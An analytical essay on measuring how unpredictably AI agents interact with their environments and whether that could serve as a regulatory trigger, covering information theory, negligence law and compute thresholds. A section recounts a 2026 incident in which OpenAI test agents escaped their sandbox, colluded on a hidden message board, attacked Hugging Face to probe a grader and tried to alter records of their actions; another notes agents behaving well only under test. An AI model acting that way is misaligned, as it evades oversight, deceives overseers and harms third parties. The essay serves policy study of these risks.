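# Measuring How Unpredictably an AI Agent Interacts with Its Environment, as a Basis for Regulation

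## Agents, environments and the idea of a regulatory trigger

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its environment and chooses actions that change it. Governments have begun to write rules for such systems, and each rule has to specify which systems it covers. Some researchers would use unpredictability as the criterion, so that the strictest rules apply to the agents whose interactions with their environment are hardest to predict. This would require a way to measure unpredictability, and there is no agreed way to do so yet.

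Three examples illustrate the terms "agent" and "environment". A thermostat reads a room's temperature and switches the heating on when it drops below a set level. A chess program reads the position on the board and picks a legal move. A modern software agent is typically a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that can also use tools, such as a web browser and a payment card. Suppose someone asks it to book a weekend in Lisbon for under 400 euros. It searches, compares prices, fills in forms and pays. If the hotel then cancels, it writes to the hotel or books another one.

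All three are agents under the usual textbook definition, which requires only sensors that take in observations and actuators that act on the world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) adopts this definition. Here, an agent means any system, clever or not, that takes in observations and chooses actions that affect something outside itself.

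An agent's *environment* is everything outside it that it can observe or affect, including people and other agents. The thermostat's environment is the air of one room, the boiler and anyone who opens the window. The chess program's is a board and an opponent. The booking agent's includes much of the web, the bank behind the card, the hotel's staff and perhaps other companies' software agents. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) provides some terms for describing how environments differ. An environment is accessible if the agent can get complete and accurate information about its state, deterministic if each action has one guaranteed effect, and static if nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. The chess program's environment is accessible and deterministic, because the program sees the whole board and each move does exactly what the rules prescribe. It is not static,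 because the opponent also moves. The booking agent's environment has none of the three properties. The agent sees one page at a time, its payment may go through, fail or go through twice, and other customers may take the last room in the meantime.

*Interaction* is the exchange of observations, actions and results between an agent and its environment. The thermostat's interaction is a short loop: cold reading, heating on, warmer reading, heating off. The booking agent's interaction is long and branches, because each page affects what the agent does next and each action affects which pages it sees. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian as saying that complex agents behave in ways their own programmers cannot precisely predict, and that this behaviour appears only through interaction with the world and with other agents. If so, an inspector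 needs to study the agent's interaction and not just its program. The setting also affects what an agent can do, since the same booking software can do much less without the payment card. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a related point about law: the risks of agents often arise when someone puts them in a new setting or gives them new abilities to act there, and these risks may have little to do with the maker's intended purpose.

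*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval. It is different from unpredictability. The thermostat is highly autonomous by this definition, because nobody approves each switching of the boiler, but anyone who knows the chosen temperature and the current one can predict what it will do. The booking agent can be more or less autonomous with no change to its underlying model. One version asks the user to confirm every payment, and another pays without asking. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, separate goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means. They trace the unpredictability of software agents to solution autonomy. A thermostat has little solution autonomy because it has only one means available.

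People use the word "autonomy" in different ways. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, find that regulators around the world have started to define it by who makes the decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the field has no standard way of classifying or measuring degrees of autonomy.

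### Triggers and proxies

A *regulatory trigger* is the measurable fact that decides whether a rule applies to a system. Chemical safety law has some of the simplest triggers. In the United States, a notice in the Federal Register (1994) set threshold quantities that identify which facilities must follow federal accident-prevention rules. The Environmental Protection Agency's *List of Regulated Substances under the Risk Management Program* puts the threshold at 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, 2,500 for chlorine and 500 for phosgene, a poison gas.

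A regulator of chemical plants cares about the chance that a cloud of chlorine kills people nearby, which depends on valves, training, wind and the distance to the nearest school. A carefully run plant with five tons of chlorine may well be safer than a carelessly run one with two. But an inspector can establish in an afternoon how much chlorine is on site, while experts can argue at length about the chance of a fatal leak. So the law uses quantity as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the risk. Speed limits work the same way. So do the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess the wider risks they create once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the rules that single out AI models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

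*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute on grounds that would apply to any regulatory trigger. A trigger should track risk, be easy to measure, and be hard to evade without also making the system less dangerous. Developers should be able to calculate it before they release the system, and outsiders should be able to check it. These requirements conflict, since the numbers most closely tied to risk tend to be the hardest to measure. Heim and Koessler therefore match the burden to the quality of the number. A crude proxy should bring only light and provisional duties, and costly or final ones should wait for a more precise measure. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly calls a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". By this standard, attaching the *strictest* rules directly to a number is hard to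 justify.

In autumn 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a task force of manufacturers, retailers, pilots' groups and police chiefs which small drones their owners should have to register. According to the FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015), the members considered the ability to operate autonomously, speed, kinetic energy, payload and flight time, among other things. They chose weight, partly because a weight limit is easy to understand and apply and would therefore encourage compliance.

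The task force derived a weight limit from a chain of estimates. A British defence study had put the chance of death at 30% when an object strikes a person's head with 80 joules of energy. Assuming a size and shape for a small drone, the task force calculated that a 250-gram drone would fall at about 25 metres per second and hit with roughly 80 joules (half the mass times the speed squared). It then assumed one failure per 100 flight hours, a city with 10,000 people per square mile, and a fifth of those people outdoors and exposed. This gave less than one death on the ground for every 20 million flight hours, which the task force judged acceptable, so it recommended exempting drones of 250 grams or less.

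Some members thought the limit would cover toys and make the scheme look silly, others wanted no exemption for any drone, and some felt they had too little time to examine the assumptions. The members agreed that the threshold was for registration only, and that the FAA should not reuse it for flight restrictions unless safety concerns required action. The FAA still exempts drones of 250 grams or less if the owner flies them only for recreation, according to *How to Register Your Drone*.

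A regulatory trigger based on unpredictability would need a chain of reasoning from a number to a chance of harm, like the one for drones, in which at least some physics or data supported each step. It would also need an instrument to measure unpredictability, as a kitchen scale measures a drone's weight.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, is the obvious place to look for a numerical measure. Claude Shannon founded the field in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Three of its quantities recur in nearly every attempt to measure unpredictability.

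*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an outcome. For an uncertain outcome X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the formula is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all possible values". With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A fair coin gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 9 times in 10 gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Tails is a big surprise with that coin, but it is so rare that the average uncertainty is less than half that of the fair coin. A fair die gives about 2.58 bits.

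TU Berlin's *Entropy and Its Operational Meaning* points out that entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. This makes it an awkward basis for regulation. An agent that books the second-best hotel one time in ten and an agent that empties the user's account one time in ten both score 0.47 bits. A chess program that chose evenly among 32 legal moves would score 5 bits on every move, although there is no apparent reason to license it.

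*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about one thing that remains once another is known:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

The conditional entropy of Y given X is the average of the entropy of Y at each value of X, weighted by how likely each value is. Suppose the fare is below the user's limit half the time, and the booking agent buys 9 times in 10 when it is below the limit and 1 time in 10 when it is above. Someone who cannot see the fare sees the agent buy half the time, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin. For someone who can see the fare, the probabilities are split 90/10 whether it is above or below the limit, so the conditional entropy is 0.47 bits.

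*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information here is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, which is how much knowing the fare reduces the observer's uncertainty about the purchase. An agent can have high mutual information with its environment and still be predictable. If a room is too cold half the time, a reliable thermostat has 1 bit of mutual information between temperature and switch, the maximum for a two-way switch. Its conditional entropy is zero, because anyone who knows the temperature can predict the switch exactly.

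### The proposal and where it stands

The proposal is to measure how unpredictable an agent's interaction with its environment is and use that measurement to decide which rules apply. An observer, who may be a person, an institution or a statistical model, uses a specified set of information to forecast what the interaction will produce. The observer's remaining uncertainty, in bits or on some other scale, is the agent's score. Agents with low scores, such as the thermostat, would face few duties or none. Duties would increase with the score, and agents with the highest scores would face the strictest rules, which could include a ban.

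Nobody has yet combined all of this in a form that a legislature could adopt, but partial versions exist. Osogami wants regulators to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human stepping in. A law could specify such a limit, but the limit would count actions rather than measure uncertainty. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose legal limits on an agent's "agency", meaning how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would measure these traits from the model's internal activity, a method they say still needs empirical testing.

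The mathematics has advanced separately from the law. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy through four information-theoretic measures, one of which is how far the agent forms beliefs independently of its human supervisors. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) proposes a quantity that operators can track from interaction data while the agent runs. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) does give regulators an entropy limit, and suggests a maximum of 0.2 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms, and 0.2 nats is about 0.29 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads 19 times in 20. But that limit applies to drift in a language model's values, so an agent could stay under it and still interact very unpredictably with its environment.

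No law appears to have adopted a numerical measure of unpredictability, though a 2026 statute could contain a little-noticed provision that does. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists benchmark scores, revenue, number of users, type of use, model size and training compute as ways of deciding which AI models call for regulation, but does not list unpredictability. The closest legal proposal, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, describes unpredictability in words rather than numbers.

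## The argument for regulating by unpredictability

The case for such a measure begins with the ways in which societies usually keep dangerous things in check. It has four premises:

1. Testing, precaution and liability all work through foresight. Somebody has to anticipate what a system might do before anyone can test for it, guard against it or fairly take the blame for it.
2. Foresight fails as an agent's interaction with its environment becomes harder to predict.
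3. The triggers in present law do not track this failure.
4. Regulators can measure unpredictability well enough to use it in a rule.

If all four premises hold, regulators should measure how unpredictably each agent interacts with its environment and apply the strictest rules where the ordinary tools work least well. Later sections discuss the fourth premise.

One objection is that a predictable system can do great harm. A program that wipes a hospital's records every Friday at noon has zero entropy and ought to be illegal. Existing safeguards work on such a program, though, because a tester would soon notice the deletions, the hospital could keep copies, and a judge would easily conclude that the maker should have known. A high score could therefore be a reason to add rules, but existing rules should apply whatever the score. The rules should also depend on how bad the possible outcomes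 are, since otherwise the chess program would face stricter rules than the one that wipes records.

### Foresight in testing, precaution and liability

A tester picks situations in advance and watches what the system does in them. The results are evidence about later use only if the later situations resemble the tested ones. They do for a thermostat, because a few dozen combinations of chosen and actual temperature cover nearly all of its use, but nobody could write such a list for the booking agent. Osogami adds that very capable agents may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over, and that testing them for a catastrophic ability in a real environment could itself do irreversible harm.

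Some precautions need less foresight than others. A safety valve deals with one failure, but a backup copy or an off switch also protects against failures that nobody has imagined. Kolt (2024) makes this case for rare and extreme harms from AI in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. Conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to measure. Yet experts in public health and finance prepare for shocks whose form they cannot forecast, and Kolt wants AI regulators to do the same, using varied strategies and giving more weight to the worst cases. This limits the first premise. Still, broad precautions can greatly reduce an agent's usefulness. Cutting the booking agent off from the internet would prevent many unforeseen harms, but it would also stop the agent from making bookings, so a regulator would want to know which agents need that kind of treatment.

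Lawyers have worked out the role of foresight most fully in liability law. The main route to compensation for careless harm is the law of *negligence*. In the UK, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an injured person must show a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and a loss. The duty dates from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) and requires reasonable care to avoid acts that could foreseeably injure the people they closely affect. Foreseeability also matters for causation. Under the American doctrine of *proximate cause*, careless people are liable only for harm that was a foreseeable result of their carelessness.

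*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the case of a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a loose instruction, and a developer cannot predict which error a model will make. If neither could foresee how the harm would come about, courts read proximate cause into the events afterwards.

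Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, anticipated the problem a decade earlier and explained why AI systems surprise people. People who are short of time settle for a good-enough answer. A computer can search far more possibilities and does not rely on the same rules of thumb, so it may reach an answer that no person considered. One of Scherer's examples is C-Path, a program for studying cancer tissue. In a large study, it found that the tissue around a breast tumour predicted the course of the disease better than the cancer cells did, contrary to medical opinion at the time. Designers want results like this, and even if they do not foresee a particular act, they intend the system to be capable of unexpected ones.

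The legal difficulty is greatest for systems that keep learning after release. Their behavior depends partly on what they encounter in use, which no manufacturer can control or predict. Scherer worried that courts might treat these experiences as a *superseding cause*, a later event that releases the original wrongdoer from liability. Victims might then have nobody to seek compensation from.

Scherer's other example, the chess program, also provides an objection to the whole argument, because an unpredictable system can be harmless. Chess programs play moves that defy the basic principles of human strategy, but those moves affect only the game, and Scherer sees no need to regulate them. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) offers courts a list of questions about AI behaviour and sensibly begins with whether unpredictable behaviour could lead to serious harm in the particular use.

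Later writers disagree about how well the law can handle this unpredictability. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, expected that injured people who relied on existing negligence law would regularly lose. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents make the problem worse because they weaken both the user's control and the manufacturer's foresight, whereas earlier systems left at least one of the two intact. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), also by Kolt, questions whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable.

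One reply is that courts can ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than its details. A driver who speeds past a school can foresee hitting a child without foreseeing which child. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers to plead that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was novel, complex or obscure, and argues that accepting this plea would misplace responsibility. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes looking for evidence in the system itself. If an agent recorded a risk in its logs, its developer can hardly claim ignorance of it. California's AB 316 already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a defence in itself.

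Yao accepts that general foreseeability can establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but doubts that it can show how to divide the blame. This seems right about the Davos case. Anyone could foresee that an agent free to negotiate might promise too much, but that does not settle how the man who gave the instruction and the company that built the agent should split the bill.

*Strict liability* avoids most of the difficulty, because the defendant pays whether or not anyone was careless. Courts usually apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims about defective products, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes it as a work-around for cases in which complicated technology makes causation or foreseeability hard to establish. Strict liability still requires some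 foresight. To buy insurance or decide to stop, a company needs to know roughly how much harm its agents will do in a year, but it does not need to know which agent will do what.

The law already deals with unpredictable people. An employer is generally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if no manager could have foreseen the particular mistake, but not if the employee had left the job for a private errand. Yao would apply this distinction to agents, using the log of the interaction to find the point at which an agent left its assigned task. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because people have a lifetime's practice in predicting other people and much less in predicting machines that search differently from the way people think. A thousand employees also usually differ enough for some of them to object when something is going wrong, whereas a company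 can start a thousand copies of one agent in an afternoon, and the copies will tend to share the same weaknesses.

The first premise therefore needs a qualification, because the tools differ in how detailed a forecast they require. Testing requires the most detail, while negligence requires predicting only the general type of harm, and strict liability only its rough total. This affects what the "strictest rules" should contain. If nobody can predict an agent in detail, more tests may add little, and a regulator might do better to rely on containment and strict liability.

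### The break-in at Hugging Face

Part of the second premise is true by definition, since unpredictability here means how far an observer fails to foresee what an interaction will produce. The argument still needs evidence that these failures can involve serious harm, and that they happen even to well-informed people who had every reason to look ahead. An incident in July 2026 provides some.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on these models had to solve hacking puzzles on isolated virtual computers, with some of the usual safeguards turned down so that the test would show their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

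METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another on an unauthorised message board. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems.

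The agents' purpose was as unexpected as their numbers. They had already found a way to produce the answers to their puzzles, but they had concluded that an automatic grader would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this activity improved the agents' scores.

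*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written by one of the investigators, lists five things Cotra got badly wrong at the start of the investigation: the number of agents, the amount of messaging, the purpose of the attack, the agents' readiness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their attempts to alter the records of what they had done. So an expert misunderstood the attack even after learning that it had happened and that more than one model was involved.

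How predictable the agents were also depended on what an observer knew. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and a forecaster who predicted that any one agent would stay out of trouble would nearly always have been right. An observer who did not know about the message board had no reason to expect an attack. But METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. For an observer who knew about the board, the uncertainty about whether a given agent on it would take part was therefore below the 0.47 bits of the 90/10 coin.

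California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16, 2026, and reads the events differently. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The next paragraph of the complaint alleges that the models "do not behave predictably". Both statements can be true, for the same reason that the speeding driver can foresee an accident. OpenAI could have foreseen that some agent would get out and do damage, even if nobody could have foreseen 700 agents attacking Hugging Face for information about a grader.

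OpenAI had warnings before the breach. According to the company, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, even a non-expert could have predicted another escape.

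Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Having said this, OpenAI could hardly argue that the general type of event was unforeseeable. But the attorney general was writing four months later, and Kolt, following the writer Nassim Taleb, observes that extreme events of this kind are hard to predict and easy to explain in hindsight.

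The incident is good evidence that detailed forecasts fail for agents like these, but rather poor evidence against rough ones. It also weakens the case for broad precautions. Isolation should protect against actions that nobody has imagined, but only if the people who build the barrier have foreseen the ways through it, and OpenAI's staff had not. A single incident cannot establish the claim in the second premise that foresight gets steadily worse as unpredictability rises. To test that, researchers would have to score many agents for unpredictability in advance and then compare the scores with the accuracy of people's forecasts.

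### What present triggers pick out

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention, but gives no unit, scale or minimum. The recital excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, which leaves out an ordinary thermostat, but it excludes them because they infer nothing, regardless of how autonomous they are.

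The Act does set a number for training compute. Under Article 51(2), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer of such a model has extra duties because of its possible effects on society as a whole. Outsiders can estimate the figure with a rule of thumb that Osogami cites:

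training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is more than three times the threshold.

Autonomy also appears in Annex XIII, which lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model that has not crossed the compute threshold. One item is evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its "level of autonomy". No calculation like the one for Llama is possible, because the annex does not specify what the levels are, how an evaluator should tell them apart, or which level would be high enough to matter.

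Training compute has an obvious weakness as a substitute, because it stops changing when training ends. If the booking agent's developer removed the step in which the user confirms each purchase and started a thousand copies, the agent's interaction with the world would become much harder to predict, but its training compute would not change.

Osogami concentrates on a related gap. Much of the reasoning ability of modern agents comes from *inference compute*, the calculation a model does while it is running, for instance when it explores many possible plans before choosing one. A threshold for training compute misses this. The natural remedy would be a second threshold for inference compute, but Osogami gives four reasons why that would not be enough:

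- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute. The answer depends on the search method, the difficulty of the task and the model.
- Several people may run the same agent at once, perhaps without knowing about each other. Many search methods are partly random, so more runs make it more likely that one of them finds a dangerous loophole. If each run has one chance in a thousand, then 1,200 independent runs have a chance of 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and no single run has used any more compute than usual.
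- It is often unclear what counts as one run, because an agent can store its results for later use by itself or by another agent.
- Some agents go on learning as they work, which blurs the line between training and inference.

The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. The agents passed their discoveries between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and METR thinks they reached several results that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A limit on compute per run would not have accounted for this pooling. However, OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible were those that used exceptionally high reasoning effort, so heavy inference compute might have served as a warning sign.

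Training compute would also have been only partly useful as a basis for regulation in this incident. Most of the attack came from an internal model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part. A compute threshold would very probably have covered both models, but it would not have shown which of them needed closer watching. Compute may also be loosely linked to unpredictability, since Kolt gives several examples of larger models, or models with longer training, that gained abilities their makers did not expect.

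California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, uses different triggers and did not cover the incident. It requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into another company. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, he objected that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

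So the third premise is right that present triggers do not measure unpredictability and that they miss most of what happens to an agent after training. But a compute threshold can still serve as the crude first filter that Heim and Koessler have in mind. A measure of unpredictability could be used at the second stage, where regulators can run a slower and more expensive test, and it would not have to replace compute to be useful.

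## What "unpredictable" can mean

A test for unpredictability needs a definition, because the word has six senses. It can refer to chance (a slot machine), ignorance (a stranger), opacity (a neural network that nobody can explain), unreliability (a car that keeps breaking down), novelty (an inventive lawyer) or an unpredictable environment (the weather). A system can be unpredictable in one sense without the other five, and reducing one kind of unpredictability may not reduce another.

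### Six senses

*Chance* is randomness in the system itself, so the same starting conditions can lead to different results. One example is a sealed box in which a radioactive source lights either a red or a green lamp, with equal probability. Everybody knows how the box works, it never breaks down, and it can do only two things. But on the standard reading of quantum physics, no amount of study would improve anyone's guess about the next colour.

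*Ignorance* is an observer's lack of facts that somebody could find out. A porch light that comes on at 7:15 every evening may surprise a new neighbour on the first night, but not after a week. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) uses the technical terms "aleatory" for chance and "epistemic" for ignorance. More observation reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that even a "frozen" system, one that has stopped learning, can respond differently to the same input if its internal state has changed slightly. Someone who sees only the inputs would mistake this for chance.

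A language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying answers even then. In one of the company's tests, described by msuiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, which agreed for the first 102 tokens before diverging.

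Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the load on the server varies. The apparent randomness in the model therefore came from other customers' traffic, which changes how many requests the server processes in each batch. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and the order matters because computers round as they go. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

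LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes this variation but runs about 34% slower on average. The software also lets users fix the "seed", the number that starts the random draws, so that outputs repeat even above temperature zero. If regulators measured only how much an agent varies between identical runs, a developer could bring the score down to zero by changing a setting, without making the agent any easier to forecast for a person encountering it for the first time.

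*Opacity* means that nobody can say why a system does what it does. Suppose a neural network reads the postcodes on envelopes and gets 999 in 1,000 right. A postal worker can predict its answer by looking at the envelope, though nobody can trace that answer through the network's millions of parameters. Opacity is therefore better described as a possible cause of unpredictability than as a form of it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a similar distinction between explaining why a robot failed to deliver a parcel and anticipating that failure.

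Explanations may not help people predict what a program will do. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 people how a simple program labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new sentences. Some participants also saw a heatmap or bar chart of how much each word had counted. The type of explanation affected how predictable people felt the program was, but had no detectable effect on how often they predicted its labels correctly. When random noise was added to the program, people made fewer correct predictions but felt just as confident. Each noise condition had only 25 people, and the program was far simpler than an agent, but these results are still a reason not to measure unpredictability with a questionnaire.

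*Unreliability* means that a system often fails at its task. An unreliable system can still be predictable, as a stopped clock is. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates reliability from predictability for this reason. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, while two show no simple pattern. A passenger who has looked at a map can tell when to avoid the first car, but has no similar way to predict when the last two will fail.

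Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this into a formula. They run an agent several times on the same task and calculate:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task, and the agent's consistency score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each solve half of a set of ten tasks on average. The first always solves the same five and always fails the other five, so p is either 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The second has a 50% chance of solving each task, so p is 0.5 and its consistency is 0. On a benchmark that measures only accuracy, both would score 50%. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task, with the temperature set to zero where they could, and found low consistency across all of them.

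*Novelty* means that a system does something nobody had listed in advance. The booking agent, asked for a cheap weekend in Lisbon, might arrange a house swap with a family there. It might do this every time, its reasons are easy to understand, and the user gets the weekend, but the user had never thought of a house swap. Novelty differs from ignorance, where the observer has listed the right answer but does not know which one it is.

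Entropy is poorly suited to unforeseen outcomes, because its formula requires a complete list of outcomes with a probability for each. A forecaster can add an "anything else" entry and give it 5%, but that entry would cover both a house swap and an emptied bank account. Novelty is also temporary, because a user who has seen one house swap will include house swaps on the next list.

Finally, the unpredictability may come from the *environment*. A thermostat in a mountain hut follows a simple rule, but nobody can predict whether the heating will be on at noon three weeks from now, because that depends on the weather. Weather is chaotic, which means small errors in measuring today's conditions grow exponentially. If the error doubled every day, keeping a forecast accurate for ten more days would require measurements about a thousand times as precise (2¹⁰ = 1,024). An engineer couldn't remove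 this uncertainty by changing the thermostat's rule without making the thermostat work less well.

Whether to count the environment's share of the unpredictability depends on the purpose of the measure. Someone comparing two thermostats would want to exclude it, by using the conditional entropy given the temperature. But it should count when deciding where an agent may operate, because the same driving software may be easy to predict on an empty motorway and hard to predict in a crowded market.

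### Hard cases

A roulette ball and wheel obey ordinary mechanics, and casinos traditionally take bets for a while after the spin has started, so a gambler can measure their motion before betting. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, timed the ball and wheel by hand and used the timings to predict which half of the wheel the ball would stop in. They were right 13 times out of 22, and betting on those predictions would have made an 18% profit. A gambler who picks at random loses 2.7% of the stake on average, because a European wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number.

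With so few spins, luck could explain that result. They therefore put a camera above the wheel for another 700 spins, and the ball landed in the exact pocket they predicted more often than it would by chance. So roulette is unpredictable largely because of ignorance, which better instruments can reduce.

It also shows how poorly bits correspond to stakes. Being right 13 times out of 22 reduces the uncertainty about which half wins only from 1 bit to 0.98 bits, but that is enough for the gambler to beat the casino.

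People can predict a strong chess program's results without being able to predict its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion, did not know which move it would choose at each turn, only that it would try to win. If such a program beats an amateur 99 times in 100, the uncertainty about the result is 0.08 bits, while the uncertainty about a single move could be several bits. No single number describes the program's unpredictability, because the moves and the result are different outcomes.

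The last case is a program with no randomness and no outside input. Rule 110, for example, updates a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The cell turns white if all three are the same colour or if only the left one is black, and otherwise it turns black. Yet Matthew Cook proved that, given a suitable starting row, this simple program can carry out any computation a computer can. There is no known general way to find out what the row will look like after a billion steps except to run the program.

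Shannon's formula gives zero bits of uncertainty about the billionth row, since the first row fully determines it. This is correct for an observer with unlimited time and computing power, but it does not help an inspector who needs a forecast within days. The inspector may still be able to forecast something less detailed. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes with no shortcut for predicting individual cells become predictable when described more coarsely.

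### Yampolskiy's argument about more capable agents

*Unpredictability of AI* extends the chess case to a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. It claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions such a system will take, even if everybody knows its goals. The proof has three premises:

1. A superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions.
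3. A person who could make the same decisions would be as smart as the superintelligence.

If somebody could predict its decisions, that person would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the first premise. So nobody can.

The argument works if "its decisions" means all of them, but then it rules out only perfect prediction. A forecaster could still get all but one decision in a million right. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can be better than random.

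The second and third premises also assume that people predict by thinking. A person without great intelligence could predict the system's decisions by running an exact copy of it, provided the system involves no randomness and the copy receives the same inputs. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, dismisses this as "prediction by cheating" because it involves no reasoned judgement about unknown behaviour. A regulator would have no reason to object to it. In practice, it would be difficult to give the copy the same inputs, because that would require copying the hotel, the bank and the other customers too.

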